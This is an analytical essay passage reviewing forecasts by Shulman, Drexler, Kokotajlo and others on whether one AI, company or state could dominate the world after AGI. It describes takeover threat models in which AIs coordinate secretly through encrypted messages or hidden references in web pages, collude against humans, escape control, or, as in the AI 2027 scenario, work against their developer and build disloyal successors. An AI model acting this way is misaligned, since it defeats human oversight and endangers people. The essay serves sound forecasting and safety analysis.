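He made a similar point about present-day AI in a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (transcript in Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*). Developers constantly create and delete instances of an AI during training, so a goal that persists through training is unlikely to include much concern for any one instance. Shulman concluded that threats of mutual destruction might not deter AIs the way they deter governments. A group of AIs could accept losing nearly all its copies if a few survived with enough equipment to rebuild an industrial civilization. He admitted that such equipment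 would be extremely demanding technically, since making computer chips now depends on enormous supply chains.

A million instances of one AI might act as a single agent, or superorganism, because they are copies of each other. But that doesn't explain why one superorganism would defeat the others. If five companies each had their own AI, there could be five superorganisms.

In the interview, Shulman suggested that different AIs might also act together. If they all want to take over and none can count on succeeding alone, they have a reason to move at the same time instead of policing each other for their developers. They could coordinate through encrypted messages, or through references in scientific papers and web pages that people wouldn't notice. But he expected them to compete over the timing, since an older AI might rather try early than be replaced by the next generation. A successful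 coalition would be a singleton only if it held together after the takeover, and Shulman gave no probability of that.

### How a small lead could grow

Shulman's other route to dominance is industrial growth. Once AIs can do research and control robots, the robots can build more factories and more robots, and a country can quickly switch this industry to making weapons. He told Patel that if one major power missed this expansion, "it would be helpless before another one that had undergone it".

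The size of the advantage depends on how quickly industry grows. For illustration, if industry doubles every year, a country that starts a year late has half as much industry as the leader once both are growing. If it doubles every three months, the late starter has a sixteenth as much. Shulman spent much of a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, answering objections to explosive growth, including doubts about whether industry could double so fast and whether extra intelligence would keep producing benefits.

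A leader might not need sixteen times as many weapons. Shulman noted that in the wars against Iraq, the United States had inflicted perhaps a hundred times the losses it suffered, largely because its weapons were smarter and better aimed. AI could improve targeting much further. It might also find hidden nuclear submarines and the trucks that carry mobile missiles, letting an attacker destroy them first. This is only a rough answer to the objection that a nuclear-armed state can resist a stronger rival. A leader would have to be confident of finding nearly every weapon, and it could lose several cities if it were wrong.

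Patel objected that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had beaten opponents with far better technology. Shulman answered that in both wars the Americans could destroy any fixed position but failed to suppress resistance person by person, partly because of ethical and legal limits. He thought an AI could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones of billions of phones, and that human authorities could misuse the same ability. If he is right, whoever wins could stay in power for a very long time.

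But he did not claim that a leader would always use its advantage. A country that is one or two years ahead can hold back from building a dangerous robot army, because it still has time to respond if someone catches up. The pressure to take risks is greatest when rivals are close together. A lead would also make it possible to pause AI development. In a second interview in 2024, he told 80,000 Hours that a pause would do much more good later, when everyone could see what AI was able to do, and that pausing voluntarily too early could waste the opportunity.

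Leads might also shrink. Shulman imagined an AI that had escaped human control offering advanced technology to countries that had fallen behind, such as North Korea, Russia or China, in exchange for places to build robots and computers. He also thought private companies might be within months of each other. He sounded nearly certain that a power would be helpless if it were left out, but he didn't estimate the chance that a major power would be left out.

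Shulman did give numbers for a forcible takeover by AI. *Carl Shulman on AI takeover mechanisms and more* quotes him as saying that in the 2000s he might have put the chance at 10 percent, partly because he expected the world to have another 40 or 50 years to prepare. By 2023 he expected less time, and his estimate had risen to one in four or one in five, depending on the day. Many AIs could carry out the takeover he had in mind, and it excludes a state dominating the world with AI it still controls, so neither figure estimates the chance of a singleton.

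## Why do Eric Drexler and others expect many AIs rather than one?

Eric Drexler expects many AIs because he sees advanced AI as a growing collection of specialized services, with no need for one agent that does everything. He gives no probability that one actor will end up dominant. His argument is mostly about how people will build AI, which doesn't settle who will control it. Other writers argue that humans could lose control of the world without any one actor gaining control of it.

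### Superhuman ability without a superhuman agent

Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, developed his model at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) calls the model "comprehensive AI services". One of his examples is a translation system that could know more history, chemistry and psychology than any person but use that knowledge only to translate texts. It would not need plans for the world's future.

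Drexler concludes that a set of AI services amounts to general intelligence if it includes the service of developing new services. Software can separate learning a skill from using it, because one system can build a second system for a new job without changing itself. People tend to think of general intelligence as something inside one mind, because a person who learns a new skill is also the one who uses it.

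Drexler applies the same reasoning to AI research. If AI can eventually take over every human task, it can take over the tasks of AI researchers, such as designing chips, inventing training methods and writing benchmarks. None of these requires a system that can do everything. Advances in AI could therefore speed up further advances across the whole field without any single AI rewriting its own code. Drexler thinks this is the most direct route to an intelligence explosion, and he sees no obvious limit to its speed. Hanson doubted that one project would win because innovations are mostly small and tend to spread, but Drexler's argument doesn't depend on that.

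If Drexler is right, a dangerous superintelligent agent would probably appear late, in a world that already had superintelligent services. He uses this to qualify Bostrom's idea of "superpowers", such as an ability to hack or plan far beyond that of the rest of civilization combined. By Bostrom's definition, at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time, so an AI could be enormously capable by today's standards and still have no superpower if others are just as capable.

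Drexler also sketches how a prepared world might contain such an agent. Superintelligent services would first simulate conflicts between attackers and defenders under conditions that favored the attackers. The world would then deploy defenses with far more resources than any attacker had, watch for dangerous physical capabilities and stop threats as they arose. He admits that this raises more questions than he can explore. One is who would be in charge. An agency that could stop every threat on Earth would be close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even if it was impartial and used thousands of separate AIs. Several powers could share the job, but each would need assurance that the others were not turning the defenses into weapons.

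### Would a single agent work better?

Critics of the model argue that people will build powerful agents anyway, because agents are more useful. In a war, an AI that sees the whole situation and acts immediately might beat a group of services that pass reports to each other and wait for a human decision. If one army automates slightly more than its enemy, the enemy has to follow. Agents would also appeal to anyone who wants an AI to make money with almost no supervision, even if services could do all the productive work in the economy.

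Drexler answers the military argument by saying that speed matters mainly for tactics, and he accepts that people may hand tactical control to AI. Strategic decisions are slower and have higher stakes. An AI that could make excellent strategic decisions could also suggest excellent options, and he expects senior officials to keep the choice for themselves. This is convincing for decisions that take weeks, but less so if AI speeds up war so much that leaders have only minutes to decide. It also doesn't answer the commercial argument.

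Language models have strengthened the objection. In 2019 Drexler imagined specialized systems for specialized tasks, but a single language model can translate, write code and explain a contract. He conceded in 2023 that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and that people would probably build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that such agents were better or safer than a well-organized group of task-focused systems. He pointed out that developers adapt general models to particular jobs through extra training and instructions.

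This concession alone doesn't make a singleton much more likely, since ten companies with a general agent each would still have ten separate agents. A bigger problem for Drexler is that thousands of services may now be copies of the same model, and Shulman argued that copies of one AI could act as a single agent. Drexler thinks developers can readily prevent such collusion by training the systems differently, having some of them compete to find flaws in the others' proposals, and giving these critics no memory of earlier dealings. These precautions seem sensible, but a developer in a hurry can leave them out.

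### Who owns the services

Even AI services with no goals of their own could make their owner dominant. A company might use them to design weapons, break into military networks and disarm every country.

Drexler does not rule out one project or state becoming dominant. He writes that AI research could remain spread over many groups or become strongly centralized, and that his model is compatible with both. If progress accelerates steeply and depends on tools that their owners keep to themselves, the leader could get far ahead, and he accepts that a large enough gap could give it a decisive strategic advantage. He also thinks it would be natural for human organizations to use AI services to pursue resources and power, even if the services did not pursue these themselves.

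Some of Drexler's reasons for preferring AI services even favor a large owner. He argues that copies of an AI should not each learn alone when a central developer can pool their experience, as a maker of self-driving cars can learn from millions of miles of driving a day. But the company with the most cars on the road then learns fastest, and may sell more cars as a result. In a later post about automated AI research, *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, he compares new capabilities to gates that open only for people who are already pushing on them. He means to encourage early work on hard and valuable projects, but the comparison also implies that today's leaders have the best chance of developing the next capability first.

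A sympathetic guide to his work, *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, lists several questions he says little about, including when people would want agents despite having powerful services, and how concentrated the economy will become now that only a few companies can afford the largest models. These two questions probably matter most for the odds of a singleton.

Drexler's model is therefore a reason to lower the probability of a ruling AI, but not of a ruling company or state. Suppose someone gives a ruling AI 30 percent and a ruling company or state 20 percent. If Drexler persuades them to cut the first figure to 10 percent, the total falls from 50 to 30 percent. But perhaps they should also raise the second figure, because services that obey their owner are more useful for taking over the world than an agent that might turn on its owner.

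### "Predictions and odds are for spectators"

In his newsletter *AI Prospects*, Drexler writes more about what states should do with AI. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler (2025) argues that no country can be confident of winning such a race. New algorithms keep reducing the computing power developers need. Governments don't know what their rivals have built or stolen, and the Volt Typhoon hacking operation went undetected in American infrastructure for years. Weapons also often perform unpredictably in their first real war. But he allows that the gap between rivals could eventually become so large that "one side might dominate the other".

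Even if nobody can be confident of winning, it may still be very likely that somebody will. If two evenly matched powers each have a 45 percent chance of dominating the world, neither should be confident, but the chance that one of them will dominate is 90 percent.

Drexler also warns that a country that believes it is losing might use nuclear weapons, for example by detonating one high above the atmosphere near its rival's coast. The electromagnetic pulse would destroy unprotected data centers hundreds of kilometers inland without directly hurting anyone. Such an attack is one way a large lead might fail to turn into dominance, but it could also start a much worse war.

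Drexler's main hope is that states will decide the race isn't worth winning. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later overview of the newsletter, he considers what happens if AI makes the world a thousand times richer. He assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to people, so the difference between getting half of that wealth and getting 90 percent of it looks small next to the risk of losing everything.

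Suppose a country has half the world's wealth today. It can cooperate and keep half of the thousandfold total, or it can try to seize 90 percent and fall back to today's wealth if it fails. If the country values wealth logarithmically, the attempt is worthwhile only with at least a 92 percent chance of success. If it values every unit of wealth equally, 56 percent is enough. Drexler's argument is therefore fairly strong for human governments that mainly want to be rich, but much weaker for leaders who want power over others, or for the kind of AI that Bostrom described, which values the last unit of resources as much as the first.

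Even a government that accepts this reasoning has to worry about its security. Drexler thinks AI will eventually make it possible to deploy defenses so quickly and on such a scale that attacking becomes pointless. But in his 2025 post he expects this last, after secure software, better ways of verifying agreements and a huge expansion of manufacturing. A leader might therefore be able to attack before anyone else can defend against it, and this is when a singleton would be most likely to form.

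The overview gives no odds, and Drexler explains why: "Predictions and odds are for spectators; participants weigh options." His basic view has changed little since 2019. He still calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity", and he thinks the spread of multi-component systems has confirmed the direction he described. But according to the guide to his work, he wants to show readers what AI they could build rather than make a straight prediction of how people will build it. He has therefore given no explicit or near-explicit estimate for a singleton, and it would be a mistake to infer a low one from his enthusiasm for services.

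Other supporters of a world with many AIs also often argue that such a world would be good. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on new technologies, presents Drexler's services as one of several ways to avoid a single center of power. It warns that a singleton could lock in bad values, attract ruthless people to the top and provoke rivals into striking first. The essay does not try to show that a multipolar outcome is more likely, and it says that most plausible scenarios in which AGI comes soon lean toward a single winner.

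In *Agentic AI and the Next Intelligence Explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three researchers with ties to Google, call the usual picture of one gigantic mind that improves itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". They think intelligence is social, and they expect AI to develop as many minds in close contact with humans if it follows the pattern of the great transitions in evolution. This is close to an explicit estimate that a single mind will not reach godlike intelligence alone. It has little bearing on dominance, because a society of AIs could belong to one company or live under one government.

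### Could the leader shut out everyone else?

Another argument for many AIs does not depend on services. Suppose several companies build powerful agents within months of each other. The first agent can win only if, before the next one arrives, it improves enough to hold the others back. If each round of improvement requires three to six months of training a new model, a leader with a six-month lead completes only one or two rounds. An AI that could improve without retraining, as people do when they learn a better way of working, might complete many more.

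The lead also depends on whether further improvement gets harder. Suppose two AIs follow the same path six months apart:

- **Improvement gets harder:** if ability grows with the square of time, the leader is 2.25 times as capable when the follower is a year old, but only 1.21 times as capable when the follower is five.
- **Steady doubling:** if ability doubles every six months, the leader always stays twice as capable.
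- **Accelerating growth:** if each doubling takes less time than the one before, the leader's advantage keeps growing.

Exponential growth alone does not turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. There is some evidence for diminishing returns, since developers have to multiply training resources for each further reduction in a model's errors. But this evidence comes from making models larger with known methods, and AIs that find better methods could improve along a very different curve.

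A leader would also have to turn its greater ability into control quickly. Earning enough money to buy out competitors, or gaining political power by ordinary means, would probably take years. A cyberattack could be much faster. An AI that got into a rival's computers could delete the rival's models, or introduce small errors that made training fail for no obvious reason. But the rival would have a nearly equal AI defending it, so the result would depend on whether attack or defense had the advantage. Good computer security makes it harder for a malicious AI to take over, but also for a well-meaning one to disable a malicious rival.

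If no one wins at the start, the weaker AIs can combine against the strongest. An AI with 40 percent of the world's power could beat any one of three rivals with 20 percent each, but not all three together. Players of strategy games often gang up on the leader, and for several centuries European states did the same to any power that threatened to control the continent.

This is a good reason to expect a balance to last for a while, but alliances sometimes fail. In ancient China, the state of Qin faced six rivals that had repeatedly allied against it, but it broke up their alliances and conquered them one after another between 230 and 221 BC. AIs might be better at keeping alliances together, but then the alliance itself could become a singleton. So could a binding bargain of the kind Yudkowsky expected among superintelligences.

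A balance of power among AIs on Earth might also leave open who controls the rest of space. An AI that controlled most of the Sun's energy could stop the others from launching spacecraft and settle the rest of the galaxy alone, even if the others survived on Earth. The case for many AIs is therefore much stronger for the first years after AGI than for the distant future.

### Losing control without a winner

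Humans could lose control in any of these worlds. In his 2022 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems would seek power in unintended ways and permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. He first put it at about 5 percent and later raised it to more than 10 percent. One system could do this, or many could, whether or not they worked together.

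Carlsmith got his original figure by multiplying the probabilities of six conditions, including that people will have strong incentives to build AI agents and that making them safe will be much harder than making them merely attractive to use. None of the six is about the number of AIs. His estimate applies to the event he described and, like the other figures for AI takeover, sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for the probability of a singleton.

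The AI researcher Andrew Critch distinguishes the danger of AI escaping human control from the danger of an economy gradually crowding humans out. In the second case, companies could replace their workers, then their managers, and finally do most of their business with other automated companies. People might lose the income and resources they need to live without any AI planning it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument from the economy to culture and government. States have had to take some account of their citizens because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and fights the wars, and taxes on its owners' profits fund the government, rulers can ignore the public much more safely. Each step towards relying on AI could be legal and even popular, and a state that kept relying on people out of principle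 might fall behind one that did not.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without one project or state becoming dominant, and competition helps to drive it. A singleton that cared about humans could halt it, for instance by forbidding companies to replace people in certain roles, while rival states would find it hard to agree on such a rule. Someone who considers gradual disempowerment the most likely disaster may therefore give a singleton a fairly low probability, at least during the decades in which humans are losing their influence. After that, the automated states and companies could go on competing indefinitely, or one of them could eventually absorb the others, and humans would have no say in the matter.

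## Why does Daniel Kokotajlo think one project could win even in a gradual takeoff?

Kokotajlo thinks one project could win because even a short lead can be a big advantage when everyone is advancing quickly. In 2019 he gave at least a 30 percent chance that one project would get far enough ahead to take over the world, even if AI progress was as gradual as Christiano expected. He later found a serious mistake in his argument and withdrew much of it. A 2023 comment, almost certainly his, implies that he still saw at least a 20 percent chance of a single dominant AI. Since then he has mostly published scenarios that illustrate how one actor could win, without estimating how likely that is.

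### Thirty years ahead

AI Impacts published Kokotajlo's essay on gradual ("soft") takeoff in September 2019. It starts from Christiano's remark that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted this for the sake of argument and estimated that a lead of about 30 years would have been decisive during the Industrial Revolution.

Kokotajlo compared armies from different periods using the Elo ratings from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He was fairly confident that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier.

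His examples were mostly about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships made those steamships obsolete a decade or so later. In a dogfight against planes 30 years older, the newer planes could keep shooting them down until they ran out of ammunition. Any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken over Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers had not resisted.

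If history runs 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of history would take between about four months and three years. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could get that far ahead because he believed one-year gaps between technology projects were normal, especially between heavily funded ones.

Kokotajlo's figure of "30%+" is his estimate of the chance that one project gains a decisive strategic advantage, assuming the world fits Christiano's description. He treated whether the advantage would be used as a separate question. He feared that an AI with bad goals would use it, whereas people who controlled their AI might hold back and help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorized AGI projects.

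Readers of the essay doubted some of the history. One argued that if the Germany of 1939 had fought in 1910, it would have run out of fuel, because Europe at that time could not have supplied enough oil or steel for its army. Kokotajlo replied that it would have conquered western Europe first, or adapted its economy within a year or two. The same reader pointed to Afghanistan, where the United States failed politically despite having close to a 30-year lead over opponents using weapons left over from a war that had ended in 1989.

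The naval examples also provide evidence against Kokotajlo's view. A new type of battleship made every older one obsolete, including those of the country that invented it, so other countries with good shipyards could switch to the new design and compete again on almost equal terms. The examples make it plausible that a 30-year lead would have been decisive, but they also suggest why no country ever had one.

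Another reader objected that the 30 years applied to large countries, which already had a sizable share of the world's resources. A project that spends $1 billion a year has about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy and would have to double about 17 times to match it, while a country with an eighth would have to double only three times. Kokotajlo answered that Cortés had started with less than a hundred-thousandth of the income and population of the region around Mexico and ruled it three years later. That example shows that income is a poor measure of the power to take over, but not how long a lead a small project would need.

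### How to stay ahead without inventing most things

Kokotajlo used a toy model to show that a project can win without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, which Hanson had argued was necessary. In the model, each project discovers ideas and decides whether to publish them or keep them secret. A project can use its own secrets and everything that anyone has published. If there are 1,000 public ideas, a leader with 50 secrets can use 1,050 and a runner-up with 30 secrets can use 1,030, so the leader is ahead even though it discovered only a small part of what it knows.

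Leaks, spies and sales all reduce the leader's stock of secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and successful spying to become only a bit more common, even if technology advanced 10 to 100 times faster, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to make a bomb. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a whole economy leaks much more than one AI project.

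He also thought a leader could afford to go about five years without selling anything. The AI company DeepMind had never made a profit by then and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year.

Christiano disputed this last point in the comments, arguing that companies normally sell what they invent because the income pays for further inventions. If AI makes the economy grow extremely fast, an investor who is rich today will be relatively poor in three years unless their investments earn money in the meantime. A project that hoards its technology would then fall behind projects that sell theirs.

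Another commenter suggested getting around this by selling the use of a technology while keeping its workings secret, as Google does with its search engine. Leading AI companies now do much the same with their best models. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax the whole AI industry and spend the money on one secret project, which would grow richer as its competitors did.

Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and he expected this to take less and less time if progress accelerated. By the end of the exchange, he and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about whether a company could do the same.

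### The mistake in the essay

In early 2021 Kokotajlo reviewed his essay and recommended against including it in a collection of the best posts of 2019. He had confused two ways of measuring a lead: the number of ideas the leader has and the follower lacks, and the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present position.

Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows as they speed up, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This represents projects that keep all their ideas secret. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research instead, it is as if a strong wind supplied 90 percent of the acceleration and pushed both cars equally. The distance still grows a little, but the gap in seconds becomes much shorter.

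For example, suppose the leader has ten secret ideas and the public adds ten ideas a year. The follower needs a year to learn as many ideas as the leader has now. If public research becomes ten times as fast, the same ten secrets put the leader only about five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, the leader would need a hundred secrets.

In 2019, Kokotajlo assumed that a project could keep a lead of about a year while everything around it sped up. He later thought that, when research was widely shared, this would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. He concluded that his core argument supported nearly the opposite of his original claim, because a widely shared takeoff automatically makes a decisive lead less likely.

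Kokotajlo still thought, as his essay's title says, that a soft takeoff *could* lead to a decisive strategic advantage. A takeoff might last several years but be very uneven. If a single corporation did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the beginning, he thought it would probably be far enough ahead to gain that advantage.

Finding 30 percent of the ideas might not give a project a decisive lead. Suppose all projects together have found 1,000 ideas. If the leader found 100 of them and kept those secret, it has all 1,000 while everyone else has 900, so it is 11 percent ahead. If it found 300, it is 43 percent ahead of the others' 700. These percentages are the same whether the ideas took a century or a month to find. A 30 percent share becomes decisive only if the share keeps growing, for example because the leader's secrets help it find new ideas faster, or if a few of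 the secrets matter much more than the rest.

Kokotajlo said he was still confused, because his model seemed to conflict with his reading of history. Small groups have overthrown large empires many times, and he thought power had become more concentrated over the centuries. He did not give a new number to replace the 30 percent, which was his estimate in September 2019, and it would be wrong to quote it as his present view.

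### The arithmetic of leads

As an illustration with invented numbers, if capability doubles every 12 months, a project that is six months ahead is half a doubling ahead, or about 1.4 times (2^0.5) as capable as its rival. If progress becomes twelve times as fast, capability doubles every month, and the same six-month lead makes the project 64 times (2^6) as capable.

But the lead will probably not stay at six months, because rivals also have AI to help them copy, steal or rediscover what the leader knows. The table shows what happens to a six-month lead under monthly doublings, depending on how much faster the rivals catch up.

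| Speed-up in imitation | Remaining lead | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 64 times |
| 3 times as fast | 2 months | 4 times |
| 6 times as fast | 1 month | 2 times |
| 12 times as fast | Half a month | 1.4 times |
| 24 times as fast | About a week | 1.2 times |

Faster progress improves the leader's position only if imitation doesn't speed up as much.

Kokotajlo's history gives a very rough idea of how large an advantage would be decisive. At today's rate, world output grows about 2.3-fold in 30 years. If a 2.3-fold advantage in capability were decisive, rivals would have to become more than five times as fast at imitation to be safe from a leader six months ahead. But output is a poor measure of military technology, so the threshold could be much higher or lower.

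A reader of Kokotajlo's review also argued that spying and leaking might speed up less than AI research because they depend largely on people, which would make a decisive lead more likely than in earlier eras. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but wasn't sure it would outweigh the automatic shrinking of leads. He was comfortable predicting only that a decisive advantage was "more likely this time around than it was in the past... probably".

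Whether a lead shrinks also depends on who benefits from the leader's AI. A company that keeps its best model for its own research speeds up only its own progress. If it sells access, rivals can use the model to speed up their research too.

Theft could also shrink a lead quickly, since a stolen AI, unlike a stolen bomb design, is ready to run. In 2019 Kokotajlo expected only a modest increase in successful spying. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he called it "quite plausible" that China would steal the trained parameters of a leading American model. Security experts at the AI companies had told him that Chinese spies had probably already infiltrated them. He said the companies could improve their security, for example by keeping research teams apart, but had largely chosen not to because it would slow them down.

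This weakens his old case for a long lead. But a thief still needs computers to run the model and has to steal again each time a better one appears, so the leader could stay ahead if it has far more chips or improves its models very quickly.

### "Not more than 80% plausible"

The closest thing to a later estimate is a 2023 comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*. The commenter is almost certainly Kokotajlo, who held the same unusually short timelines and had adjusted the same forecasting model in the same way. When asked whether there would almost certainly be a singleton AI, he answered that several competing groups were plausible, "though not more than 80% plausible", and that he could easily imagine a single one.

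If the probability of several groups is at most 80 percent, and the only alternative is one AI, the probability of one AI is at least 20 percent. It could be 30 or 60 percent, because the comment gives no upper limit. The 20 percent is inferred from the number Kokotajlo gave for several groups. It is presumably conditional on a takeoff happening, because if nobody builds AGI, there will be neither one dominant AI nor several.

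In the 2021 exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, the commenter who was probably Kokotajlo put the probability of a unipolar takeoff between 50 and 90 percent. That doesn't have to conflict with the 2023 comment, because in 2021 he counted AIs with very similar values as one, while the 2023 comment contrasts a single AI with competing groups.

In the same discussion, he explained that he expected AI to take slightly more than three years to go from doing 20 percent of AI research and development to doing all of it, and then less than six months to reach superintelligence. In the model he used, AI algorithms became about 100 million times as efficient in those last six months, though he didn't take that part very seriously.

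A 100-million-fold improvement in six months is about one doubling a week. At that rate, a project one month ahead of an otherwise identical rival would have algorithms about 20 times as efficient. Rivals would have plenty of time to get close in the three years before that, but even a small remaining gap could become a large one in the final months, which helps explain why he took both outcomes seriously.

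Kokotajlo didn't think having several groups would help people much. He considered the groups "very likely to coordinate to disempower humans", so they would look like a singleton to humans even if they were rivals. He cited colonialism as a precedent. The colonial powers constantly fought one another, and so did individuals within the conquistadors' expeditions, but they still conquered much of the world.

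Others in the discussion replied that coordination is hard for AIs too, and that AIs could trade or ally with humans instead. The case of Siam gives some support for this, since it stayed independent partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer between their colonies. But Siam was an exception, and it had to give up a good deal of territory. Rivalry between AIs might likewise save some people without leaving humans in charge.

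Kokotajlo imagined the conflict among the AIs ending in a negotiated settlement, which might or might not create a singleton in Bostrom's sense. His probability of a singleton should therefore be higher than his probability of a single winning AI, but he didn't say in the comment how much higher.

### How the race ends in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI until 2024 and then founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. In April 2025 he and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years. A video by 80,000 Hours summarizes the plot, which splits into two endings.

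The story's leading company, OpenBrain, represents the leading American developers and keeps its best models for its own research. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of them, but OpenBrain builds better ones within months. By the time OpenBrain has a model called Agent-4, it makes a year's worth of progress every week, and China is two months behind.

Two months at that rate is almost nine years' worth of progress. So in the story, a lead that would be unremarkable today becomes enormous because research is so fast. The story also shows how a theft can remove a lead and faster research can then rebuild it.

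OpenBrain then finds evidence that Agent-4 is working against it. A committee of ten company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the "race" ending, they carry on. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's. The successor makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, which is also disloyal to its makers, and the two design a single AI to replace them both. That AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 and keeps control of the Earth.

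In the "slowdown" ending, the committee stops using Agent-4, and OpenBrain builds AIs it can trust. The American and Chinese superintelligences again reach a settlement, but on terms that favor the United States. The Chinese government later falls, and countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but is plainly under American control. The American AIs answer to the small committee, so this ending also raises the danger of a few people seizing power.

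Both endings have a singleton, run by an AI in one and by people in the other. But the leading AI doesn't outgrow and crush everybody else in either ending, as it would in a foom. China is close enough behind that the leading AI has to bargain with China's AI or win it over. The scenario is therefore closer to the 2023 comment, in which competing groups of AIs reach a settlement, than to the 2019 essay, in which one project wins by itself.

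The endings don't give the odds of either outcome. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the team wrote the story one period at a time, each time choosing the continuation that seemed most plausible, and this led to the race ending. For the other ending, the team assumed an acceptable outcome and looked for the smallest change to the story that might lead to it. He said this second ending showed humanity "getting quite lucky" and did not recommend it as a plan.

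Even the race ending can be very unlikely as a whole. If a story has ten steps and each has a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all ten is about 3 percent. But many other stories could also end in an AI takeover or a singleton, so the probability of either outcome would be higher than 3 percent.

### Ten minds

In his 80,000 Hours interview with Rodriguez, recorded on 9 September 2025, Kokotajlo described a future with one to five leading companies, each running one to three of its smartest AIs in a million copies. He said about ten minds would then "get to decide almost everything". Like Shulman, he counted all the copies of one AI as a single mind.

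Kokotajlo gave no probability for this. His range for the number of companies includes one, which would make that company's AIs dominant, and five, which might leave no company dominant. Ten minds that disagreed would also be a multipolar outcome, even if everyone else had little say. The remark is evidence that he expected power to become extremely concentrated, but it doesn't show how likely he thought a single winner was.

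He also thought a lead in AI would matter in the physical economy. He expected superintelligences to appear inside the companies while the rest of the economy still looked much as it does today. Their owners would then convert car factories to make robots and start the kind of industrial expansion Shulman had described. In *AI 2027*, he and his colleagues guessed that superintelligences could transform an economy about five times as fast as people did during the Second World War.

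Later, a fully automated economy might double every few weeks or even every few hours. He based this upper limit on grass and algae, which double that fast on little more than sunlight and water. If the robot economy doubled every three weeks, a country two months ahead would have about seven and a half times as many robots as a rival on the same path. But both sides would first have to convert their factories, and a two-month lead would matter much less during that slower stage.

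Like Shulman, Kokotajlo thought that a major power could not safely miss this expansion. He added that a power that missed it might even lose its nuclear deterrent. This gives a leader a strong reason to build up its forces, but it also gives both sides a reason to agree to stop the race.

He had seen the second reaction in war games that he and his colleagues ran while preparing *AI 2027*. About ten people at a time played the American president, the Chinese leadership, company heads, the AIs and others. In probably a majority of the games, there was strong demand for a deal between the countries. The main obstacle was that each side feared the other would keep a secret data center. The games are weak evidence of what governments would do, since the players had no real power to lose, but they do show that people who think through such a race don't always conclude that the leader should try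 to win it.

### From *AI 2027* to *AI 2040*

Kokotajlo was less confident that AGI would arrive in 2027 than many people inferred from the title *AI 2027*. His median date for AGI moved to 2028 while the team was writing the scenario, and by the September interview it was 2029. He put 80 or 90 percent probability on AGI arriving within roughly the next ten years and the rest on much later dates, including the possibility that AI research stalls for decades.

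He said the main reason for the later date was an improved forecasting model. Two studies by the evaluation group METR also influenced him. The first found that the length of the coding tasks AI could usually complete was doubling about every six months, which gave him a trend to extrapolate. The second found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down, although the programmers believed the tools had sped them up. He inferred from this that AI companies' reports of faster research were probably exaggerated. The second study was reasonable evidence about the tools of early 2025, but it is weak evidence about later ones.

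None of these dates is a forecast of dominance. Someone could move their forecast for AGI from 2027 to 2029 without changing their view of whether one project would win once it arrived.

At the time of the interview, Kokotajlo was working on another scenario, which he thought he might call "AI 2030". Readers had complained that his work was depressing, and he wanted to describe a future worth aiming for. He favored national rules on AI development and international agreements to apply similar rules everywhere. Governments would track most of the world's AI chips, and devices attached to the chips would eventually verify what they were doing.

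*AI 2040: Plan A*, which he published with many co-authors in 2026, develops this kind of proposal. According to Lawfare, it recommends ways to delay superintelligence and describes a scenario in which the United States and China are extremely open with each other about their AI research, so that neither feels forced to race. If research is that open, a lead is hard to hide and easy to copy. Kokotajlo's correction implies that a single winner is least likely under those conditions.

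The plan is a recommendation, so it doesn't show that Kokotajlo had come to expect several powers in balance. It could even lead to a singleton by treaty, a route Bostrom had described, if the two countries set up a joint authority strong enough to stop any AI project on Earth, including their own.

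## Did forecasts after 2020 turn from a dominant AI to a dominant state?

Forecasts turned only partly toward a dominant state. The 2008 debate was about a small team whose AI might outgrow the world, while the best-known writing since 2024 is about a national project that wins a race for superintelligence. But most of this change came from new writers, and hardly any earlier forecaster switched from expecting a dominant AI to expecting a dominant state. None of the main new writers gave a probability that a state will dominate the world, so there are no before-and-after numbers to compare.

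### When the race between states became prominent

By 2021, even Yudkowsky no longer mainly expected a small team to win. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay in which the US government takes charge of building superintelligence to beat China.

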